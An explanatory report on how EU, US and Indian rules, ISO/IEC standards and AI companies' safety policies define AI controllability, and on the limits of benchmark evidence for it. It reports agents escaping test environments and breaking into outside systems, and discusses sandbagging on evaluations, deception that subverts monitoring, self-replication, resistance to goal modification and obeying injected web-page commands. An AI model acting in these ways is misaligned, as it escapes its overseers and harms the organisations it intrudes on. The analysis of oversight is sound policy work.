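# What AI rules mean by controllability and what benchmarks measure

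## How a legal requirement is turned into test evidence

In AI regulation, a system is controllable if a person or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. The European Union's AI Act, the technical standards that support it and the safety policies of AI companies all require some form of controllability, such as the ability to direct, oversee or stop a system, or to predict what it will do. Much of the evidence that a system meets these requirements comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Caban (2026) observes in *Measurement Without Validity* that deployment decisions, safety certifications and compliance claims for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) are all based on such scores.

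Suppose a provider, the company that develops an AI system and places it on the market, writes in its compliance file, "The model follows 95% of instructions, so it is controllable." Even if the figure is accurate, it may cover only formatting instructions such as "answer in under 200 words" or "use three bullet points", which don't test whether the system will halt a half-finished bank transfer. The figure is also an average over single instructions. If failures are independent, a system that receives twenty instructions during a job will follow all of them only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. If failures cluster, more jobs will have none and a few will have many, but the average will be the same. The instructions the system fails to follow could include "stop". The provider also hasn't explained why 95% is enough, rather than 80% or 99.99%.

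### From duty to claim

Since 1985, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman. For AI, the European Parliament and the Council set the requirements in the AI Act. Article 14, for example, requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. High-risk systems include those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission then asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the requirements into specifications. Its request covers ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness and conformity assessment, according to its *General FAQ* on AI standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, drafts the standards with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend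 the meetings but do not draft. When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The reference in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat a system that complies with the standard as complying with the law unless they can prove that it does not. In its standardisation request, the European Commission limits the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard, or the relevant part of it, covers. A provider that cites a standard on logging therefore gets no presumption of conformity for human oversight. An annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to the articles.

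Even a finished standard may not contain a test. It may require that a person can override an output but leave open how a provider should show this. The provider can then choose the tasks, conditions, scoring rule and pass mark itself, or use a public benchmark, for which researchers made those choices earlier, probably without the AI Act in mind. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the ISO/IEC 42119 series, international guidance on testing AI, as under development. The provider or a contractor runs the test, and the provider uses the score to claim that the system meets the requirement. For some high-risk systems, an independent assessor examines that claim before the system goes on sale. For many others, the provider does its own assessment, and the first outsider to examine the claim may be a regulator that already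 has reason to suspect a problem.

The deployer, the organization that uses the system in its work, comes last in this sequence but may hold much of the actual control. It decides who watches the system and what authority they have. A provider's test score cannot cover those decisions, because the deployer makes them after the provider runs the test.

For general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, no harmonised standard connects the legal requirements to tests. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the Commission had not requested such standards by October 2026. Providers rely instead on a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, providers of systemic-risk models (those capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest duties for models) commit to evaluating their models. They also commit to sending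 a report on each model and its risks to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, before the model reaches the market. The Code gives no presumption of conformity. Its stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, acknowledge that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can therefore weigh a signatory's good evaluation results, but it may also decide that they are irrelevant.

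### What a score can be evidence of

A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with the software, permissions, interface and people around it. A test of the model alone can overstate or understate how controllable the system is. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model stops whenever a user types "stop". In a retailer's refund system, the same model feeds a queue that has already released forty payments, and typing "stop" does not reverse them. Conversely, a model that keeps running after the user types "stop" may be part of a system whose operator can cut its access to the payment service with one switch.

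The draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards institute DIN issued for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), deals with the whole AI system. It has clauses on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state. It also covers reaction times, measures the provider leaves to the deployer, and testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A benchmark that scores a model's text responses to prompts does not test any of these oversight functions.

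Capability, which is what a model can do, is also easy to confuse with propensity, which is what it tends to do. If testers tell a model to switch off a monitoring program and it succeeds in eight attempts out of ten, they have measured a capability. To measure the propensity, they would give it an ordinary programming job in which the monitor happens to be in the way, and count how often it switches the monitor off without being told to. If the model cannot disable the monitor even when testers have drawn out its best effort, it will not do so during the programming job, but success in the first test does not show that it would ever try in the second.

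Propensity tests also have a statistical limit. If the unrequested shutdown never occurs in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, found by solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. At 100,000 jobs a day, that upper limit would allow about a thousand shutdowns daily, assuming those jobs resemble the test jobs. The 95% result for instruction following mixes capability and propensity. A model may miss a word limit because it counts badly or because it gives the limit little weight against other aims, and only the second reason would much worry someone who needs the model to halt on command.

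Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. An idle agent can pass whenever the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged. The problem is worse for control, because an idle agent would get full marks on any test of whether an agent refrains from forbidden actions. Such a test needs to be paired with a measure of whether the agent does its job. Caban separately discusses content validity, which is whether the tasks cover the whole property or only the part that is easy to score. The formatting instructions in the 95% claim lack content validity. Word limits are convenient for a benchmark because a short program can check them, but that does not show that they represent control in general.

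A test can measure the right property and still have low external validity, meaning that its results do not hold well outside the test setting. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. Caban reports an experiment that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations also underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed margin would not correct the score. A test of whether an agent obeys a customer's correction would be open to the same doubt if the customers were simulated.

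Caban argues that these weaknesses multiply. If task design loses 30% of the valid signal, simulation 20% and scoring 25%, then 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and it is probably more useful as a warning than as a calculation, because it treats the losses as independent and Caban could not put a number on the scoring term for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups. Still, it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that good scoring cannot make up for badly chosen tasks.

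### The rules in force in December 2026

The duties for systemic-risk models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

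The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late, according to its recitals. Standalone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems embedded in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that standalone systems that reach the market before the 2027 date come under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private firm could therefore use a hiring system released in November 2027 for years without its provider having to show, under the Act, that people can oversee it.

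The Act has only one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, which acquired that status on 14 October 2026, according to the regulation database Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it specifies the provider's quality management system under Article 17. Compliance therefore shows that a company has procedures for building and documenting its systems, but not that anyone can stop one of them. The standards closer to control are still drafts, marked by the prefix "prEN", and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives consultation dates for several of them. Human oversight has moved from prEN 18229-1, which now covers only logging, to prEN 18229-3, so older documents may use the old number.

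| Standard | Subject | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Provider's quality management | Harmonised since 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Consultation to 20 August 2026 | Danish Standards |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry to 7 October 2026 | DIN |
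| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Consultation to 30 July 2026 | Danish Standards |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

No provider can yet claim the presumption of conformity for human oversight, whatever its test results. Some drafts may become standards with known defects, because the fast track in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft that passes its enquiry to skip the formal vote, with any comments dealt with in the next version. In late November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

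The first serious test of the Commission's powers over models concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first round of such requests to leading providers covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Providers could answer little of this with benchmark scores. As of 6 December, no formal investigation was open. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes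 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a provider places something on the market, and that its application to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Bloomberg's sources suggest a middle course, in which the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.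 It would then judge the provider's risk assessment rather than the escape itself. If the narrower reading prevails, a provider would have to give the AI Office evidence about loss of control only for models it brings to market.

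## What laws and standards mean by control

Whether an agent that breaks out of a test environment has escaped human control depends on whose definition of control applies. Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how fields outside AI use the terms "oversight" and "control". They warn that requirements for human oversight could write vague or inconsistent ideas of both into the rules, and they name the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the OECD's AI Principles as texts that use such language. The vagueness is a practical problem for testing because nobody can design a test of control, or reject an irrelevant one, without first settling who is supposed to control what.

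### The two conditions in ISO/IEC TS 8200

The most detailed treatment is *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200), a technical specification for people who design and use AI systems. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it as guidance in April 2024. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system", a definition taken from ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 vocabulary for AI.

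Controllability is a property, so it concerns what a system makes possible rather than how it has behaved so far. A system may be controllable even if nobody has ever had to interrupt it, and years of pleasing its users don't show that it is.

ISO/IEC borrows its definition of the verb "control" from engineering. To control a system is to monitor its output, compare it with the expected output and take corrective action when they differ. A thermostat does this with room temperature. A person who types a prompt and reads the answer does it only if they know what the answer should have been and can take corrective action if it is wrong.

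To be controllable, a system must show its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and execute instructions that move it from one state to another. For example, if an AI system shifts electricity between the districts of a city, the engineer on duty needs a display that shows the load on each line and whether the system is switching lines, waiting for approval or halted. The engineer also needs an instruction that moves the system from "switching" to "halted". If the system replies "Understood, stopping now" but keeps switching lines, it fails the second condition because its state has not changed.

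Control theorists usually treat observability and controllability as separate properties. ISO/IEC requires both under the name controllability, which seems right for a human operator. An engineer with a switch but no display would not know when to use it or whether it had worked.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines a state as one of several stages or phases of a system's operation. It recommends that designers choose states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, are visible to qualified people through tools such as logs, and can be entered through a defined set of operations. Such states are easy to define for a lift, but a language model has billions of numerical parameters that do not divide into a handful of named phases. Developers can define states for the software around the model, such as "drafting a plan", "awaiting approval" and "making payments", but a tendency to pursue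 a goal that nobody set would not show up as one of them. TS 8200 is therefore easier to apply to a whole system than to the model inside it.

### Control points, handovers and the out-of-control state

A control point is the part of a system's interface where a controller can apply a control. It may be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The control points available for a particular purpose form a "span of control". In the electricity example, the night engineer's span might include the pause function and a manual breaker, but not the setting that caps the load on each line.

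In a transfer of control, control points pass from one controller to another, and the system's behaviour need not change at that moment. One controller disengages by releasing the control points, and the other engages by taking them over and perhaps confirming it. Problems can arise between the two steps. For example, if an automatic supervisor releases the grid system at 02:00:00 and the engineer takes over at 02:00:20, the system has no controller for twenty seconds. ISO/IEC says designers should remove or reduce this kind of uncertainty, and that a handover should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity and interrupt both sides as little as possible.

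The cost of control covers the resources a controller uses and the external effects of the intervention. Halting the grid system takes an engineer a few seconds but may also leave a district without power. A test that records only whether the system halted would miss the outage.

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones, so whoever calls a state safe must show that it is. A halted system can be in an unsafe state, for instance if it freezes while a line is overloaded. The definition relies on the phrase "loss of control", which has no entry in the specification's list of terms.

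ISO/IEC defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. It lists interrupted communication, system defects, limited resources and security problems as causes, but does not claim that the list is complete.

The word "cannot" suits machines whose behaviour follows directly from their abilities. A pump that can receive a stop signal and act on it will stop, but a language model may be able to carry out an instruction and still not do so because its training has given other aims more weight. Although "cannot" could be read to cover this case, since nothing the controller sends has any effect, the causes that ISO/IEC lists are mostly ones an engineer would find with a cable tester or a log file. A provider could check them all without examining what the model tends to do.

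ISO/IEC holds that people can test how effective control is, and that such tests should account for the design of the handover. TS 8200 has separate clauses on functional and non-functional testing, and an annex with an example of how to document the results. Tests that follow this approach would operate each control point, time the handover and check which state the system ends up in.

### Controllability as a prerequisite of oversight

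ISO/IEC calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight of an AI system", because a human-machine interface is useless unless the machine has functions for it to operate. Controllability is necessary for human oversight but not sufficient, since the controller may be "another external agent", which can be software. ISO/IEC describes a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control. It says the controlling agent can use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to work out its control logic. One AI supervising another could therefore meet the definition without human involvement.

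The claim that controllability is necessary is strongest for systems that act by themselves and weaker for systems that give advice. If the grid system opens and closes lines without asking, an engineer with no control point can only watch. A recruiter, however, can discard an AI ranking of job applicants and read the CVs instead, even if the ranking software accepts no instructions. Under the AI Act, the power to discard the ranking is part of human oversight. TS 8200 is about automated systems, so it may not have been written with cases like the recruiter's in mind.

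ISO/IEC also goes through its other AI documents and separates its own meaning of control from three others:

- "User controllability", in the quality model ISO/IEC 25059, is an aspect of usability. It emphasises the interface, whereas TS 8200 is more concerned with the functions that allow for control.
- "Control risk", in the functional safety report ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a repeated process of assessing risks and reducing them.
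- In ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, control is an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk.

Anyone who reads compliance files needs to distinguish between having controls and being able to stop the system. A company may truthfully report that it has forty controls, meaning training courses, sign-off procedures and access rules, when none of them would stop the system.

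"Autonomous" also has a narrow meaning in the ISO/IEC (2022) vocabulary. A system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can change its goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. An agent that writes software unattended for two days is therefore automated, but it would be autonomous if it could abandon that task and take up another on its own.

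### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, contains no amendments to the article, so the Digital Omnibus postponed this duty but did not change its wording.

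Paragraph 4 sets out what the provider must enable the overseers to do:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the system's output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
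- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows. They overlap with the ISO/IEC condition that a system must represent its state, but they also require the overseer to understand where the system is likely to go wrong. Point (b) has no counterpart among the ISO/IEC conditions, because automation bias is a weakness of the person. The system must respond to a person only under (e) and, if it acts on its own output, under the powers in (d) to override and reverse. A system that ignored every instruction could still satisfy the rest of (d), as long as a person could discard its output.

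Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to exercise five abilities, but not to guarantee that they will catch every error. Whether people with all five abilities do catch errors is an empirical question.

How much a particular provider must do depends largely on a few qualifying words. The strictest is "effectively", in paragraph 1. It should rule out a stop button that nobody can reach in time, but the article sets no numerical threshold, such as a maximum delay or a minimum share of errors caught. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. That suggests judging oversight by the harm it prevents. A high score on obeying instructions would be relevant only if the provider could connect it to preventing such harm.

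The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities and can loosen the requirement. The provider of a CV-ranking tool could argue that a stop button adds little when each ranking takes two seconds, and that the recruiter's control comes mainly from being free to disregard the ranking. The provider of the grid system could hardly make the same argument. Paragraph 3 similarly requires measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

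The phrase "when technically feasible" qualifies only the measures that the provider builds into the system. Paragraph 3 also allows measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, so a provider that cannot build a reliable stop function into its software may have to tell the deployer to install a manual breaker. If neither kind of measure makes effective oversight possible, the system fails paragraph 1 on a plain reading, because nothing in Article 14 excuses it, though a provider would no doubt argue that paragraph 1 can't require the impossible.

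Paragraph 5 sets a much more concrete rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector could check compliance from the deployer's records without testing the model.

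### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice addresses control by treating its loss as a risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's rules for systemic-risk models, lists loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always consider, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loss of control covers risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

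The three verbs call for different evidence. Directing a model means giving it tasks or instructions, modifying it means retraining or otherwise altering it, and shutting it down means ending its operation. Because the Code joins the verbs with "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough to raise the concern. Because it includes the word "reliably", a model that shuts down on nine attempts out of ten could already raise the concern. The Code gives no success rate above which the concern would no longer apply.

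Shutting down a *model* is also harder to define than shutting down a system. A company can quickly switch off its own service, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, other people may be running thousands of copies that it cannot reach. Read literally, the definition might count every open release as a loss of the ability to shut the model down. That probably isn't the intent, since the sources of risk listed after the definition are all things a model might do or be inclined to do. But elsewhere the Code does list "release and distribution strategies" among the general sources of systemic risk.

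The Code names eight possible sources of loss of control:

- misalignment with human intent or values;
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to tell that someone is evaluating it;
- self-replication;
- self-improvement;
- deception;
- resistance to goal modification;
- power-seeking behaviour;
- autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems.

Judging by the Code's longer lists of risk sources, the eight items include both capabilities, such as self-replication, and propensities, such as power-seeking. Deception appears under both headings, because a model may be able to deceive without being inclined to. A provider that tests only for capabilities would leave several of the eight untested.

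The glossary's definition of deception covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and one of its examples is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A provider that wants to use test results to rule out loss of control must therefore consider whether the model could have recognised the test.

These sources barely overlap with the causes of an out-of-control state in TS 8200. ISO/IEC lists broken communication and scarce resources, while the Code lists ways a working model might act against its operators. The two documents also differ in what they cover. According to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter applies only to providers of models, not to AI systems, although providers should take account of the software and computing resources around a model where these are reasonably foreseeable.

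### Control in US instruments

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, covers "frontier developers", those who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law refers to control in several places but does not define it.

One kind of catastrophic risk is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Another kind is a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" when it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The statute does not explain what makes oversight meaningful.

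The rules on reporting incidents use different thresholds. A developer must report a "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. This second duty applies even if no one is injured, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The normal deadline is 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

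These thresholds exclude some cases that the EU's definition covers. Suppose a model copies itself to a server abroad without deceiving anyone, then does nothing. Humans have arguably lost the ability to shut it down, so the case fits the Code's definition. Under California's law, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report, because nobody has been hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion and the model deceived no one.

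The statute refers to a "developer or user," but a model can be under the control of one and not the other. Developers train models to refuse some user requests, and a model that refuses is outside the user's control on that point because it is under the developer's. The damage threshold probably keeps such cases out of the statute in practice, but a test of whether a model is under control still needs to specify whose control it means when the two conflict.

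The definitions in New York's RAISE Act match California's on evading control, loss of control and subverting controls. The official text is the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

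California and New York both require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework covering topics that include the risk of a model circumventing oversight mechanisms during internal use. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic. New York's wording, given in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is stricter and requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. Neither state prescribes a test, and both let developers define the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so much of what control means in practice comes from the companies' own policies.

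The NIST framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes for organisations to achieve. Policies should define and differentiate the roles of people who oversee AI systems (Govern 3.2), and the organisation should define, assess and document its processes for human oversight (Map 3.5). Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and "can fail safely", especially beyond the limits of its knowledge, and safety metrics should reflect response times to failures (Measure 2.6). Manage 2.4, reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, comes closest to a power to intervene. It calls for mechanisms, with clearly assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems based on their performance.

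NIST generally uses "controls" to mean measures for managing risk, the sense that ISO/IEC set aside. A US company that describes its AI controls in NIST's terms and a European assessor who reads the description with TS 8200 in mind could easily misunderstand each other. One NIST outcome, Measure 1.1, requires organisations to document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. A company making the 95% claim about formatting instructions would therefore have to record that it had not measured whether anyone can stop the system.

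### India's adoption of the international texts

India has adopted the ISO/IEC vocabulary unchanged, through technical standards rather than statutes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems*, published in June 2024, adopts ISO/IEC TR 5469 without deviations. Its foreword also lists an Indian Standard identical to ISO/IEC 22989, so India's national standards include the definition of controllability that TS 8200 is based on.

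Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly. In this field, the controlled object is usually equipment such as a press, a boiler or a train, and AI may be part of the system that controls it. The AI can therefore be the controller, whereas Article 14 is about people overseeing AI. The Indian text also covers control of the AI itself, for instance through a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits.

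Its introduction states that engineers can show that a model of a function meets safety requirements when they know the scientific relationship between the function's inputs and its behaviour, but that this is hard to show when they don't. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that if a system keeps learning in use, its behaviour moves progressively away from what engineers tested. A certificate of control for such a system would therefore lose value with every update, even if the original test was good.

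### One incident under seven texts

Suppose the city's grid system is built on a systemic-risk model. An engineer presses "stop", but the system keeps switching lines for four minutes. The engineer then isolates it with a manual breaker, and nobody is hurt.

Under TS 8200, the cause matters. If the stop signal could not reach the system, the system was in an out-of-control state until the breaker took effect. Under Article 14, the incident is evidence about the design. The provider could point to the breaker as a "similar procedure", and a regulator could answer that four minutes is too long for effective oversight. The Code would have little bearing on a loose cable, but if the model had received the instruction and carried on, people's ability to shut it down *reliably* would be in doubt. California and New York would not require a critical safety incident report, assuming there was no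 deception or enormous damage. An organisation using NIST's framework would compare the four minutes with its own risk tolerance. A functional safety engineer working from the Indian standard would first check whether the safety function kept the grid within safe limits, and only then examine the model.

None of the seven texts defines control as obedience to a prompt. The closest is the ISO/IEC condition that a system accept and execute instructions. A prompt can be such an instruction if an authorised controller sends it through a control point and it changes the system's state, but "Use three bullet points" changes only the form of an answer. The Code's term "direct" also covers something like instruction, but it concerns whether humans keep a reliable ability to direct the system, and a missed word limit is weak evidence that they have lost it.

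Following instructions can itself be a failure of control. An agent that reads a web page and follows a command hidden there by an attacker is obeying someone who is not an authorised controller. A model that gives a user expert help with a biological weapon is doing what the user asked, but California classes that as a catastrophic risk. A benchmark that rewarded a model for doing whatever its input requested would give it a higher score for both behaviours, which the rules are meant to prevent.

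| Text | Who controls | What they control | When | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | An authorised human or another external agent, possibly software | An automated AI system | In operation, with design work throughout the life cycle | The system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People to whom human oversight is assigned | A high-risk AI system and the use of its output | While the system is in use | The design does not enable effective oversight, even if no harm occurs |
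| EU Code of Practice | "Humans", not further specified | A systemic-risk model | Throughout the model's life cycle, including development | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The frontier developer or the user | A frontier model | Development, storage, use and deployment, including internal use | Evasion of control on a catastrophic scale, loss of control that injures or kills, or deception that subverts controls and raises catastrophic risk |
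| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Staff whose roles the organisation defines | An AI system and the risks around it | Before deployment and regularly in operation | The system cannot fail safely, or its remaining risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance |
| Indian Standard IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A safety-related system, which may itself contain AI | Equipment, or an AI system under supervision | Throughout the safety life cycle | A safety function does not work correctly |

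## What AI companies' safety policies mean by control

US states and the EU largely let AI companies decide how much risk of losing control is too much. The companies set this out in frontier safety policies, which describe the findings that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds mainly for what a model can do. In 2025 xAI set a limit on how often its models lie and published enough scores for outsiders to see how that limit worked in practice.

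### Where the four companies draw the line

xAI takes its definition straight from the EU's Code of Practice. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, loss of control means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The evidence it accepts includes behavioural tests, simulated deployments in sandboxes (closed test environments), red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the system fail, and monitoring after release. The framework mentions "risk tiers" but describes none for loss of control, and it contains no numerical threshold. The decision rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", so an outsider can't tell what result would have stopped a release. xAI may have numbers that it does not publish, since xAI's *Grok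 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports biology scores below the framework's "safety thresholds".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model under development reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. The framework puts "undermining safeguards" on a separate list of research topics without thresholds, so a model's ability to evade monitors would not trigger action by itself.

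OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to align its practices with California's law and the EU Code, addresses control more directly. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models that only its staff use, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of that framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

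Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, addresses control through a threshold for AI research ability, which a model reaches if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic must make an affirmative case that identifies the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, from September 2025, comes closest to a threshold for control itself. Under it, the company assesses whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind calls this approach exploratory. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 texts are a better guide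 to how each company frames the problem than to its exact duties in December 2026.

"Cannot rule out" sets a demanding standard because the company needs evidence that the model lacks the capability. Once a model passes the capability test, the company no longer has that evidence and needs another reason to think the model will stay under control.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's first policy relied on a propensity. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on 20 August, the criterion for deployment under the heading of loss of control was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI argued that exact scenarios for losing control are speculative and hard to specify, so it would measure tendencies that might make them worse, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the model's own judgement). It planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks,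 but gave no reason for choosing one half.

The rule is no longer in force. xAI repeated it word for word in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December and written to comply with California's law, and added no second threshold for loss of control. The June 2026 version does not mention MASK, so the limit was in force for about ten months.

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) contains 1,000 questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), testers first put the model in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie, then ask it in an independent setting to find out what it believes, and compare the two answers. For example, they might ask a model to write for a tobacco lobby and then ask whether smoking causes lung cancer. If the model answers "no" as a lobbyist but consistently answers "yes" when asked neutrally, it has lied. If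 it dodges the question as a lobbyist, the answer does not count as a lie because it does not explicitly contradict the model's belief.

This design separates honesty from accuracy, which is MASK's main strength. A model isn't counted as lying when it repeats a false belief, and it gets no credit for accurate beliefs if it contradicts them under pressure.

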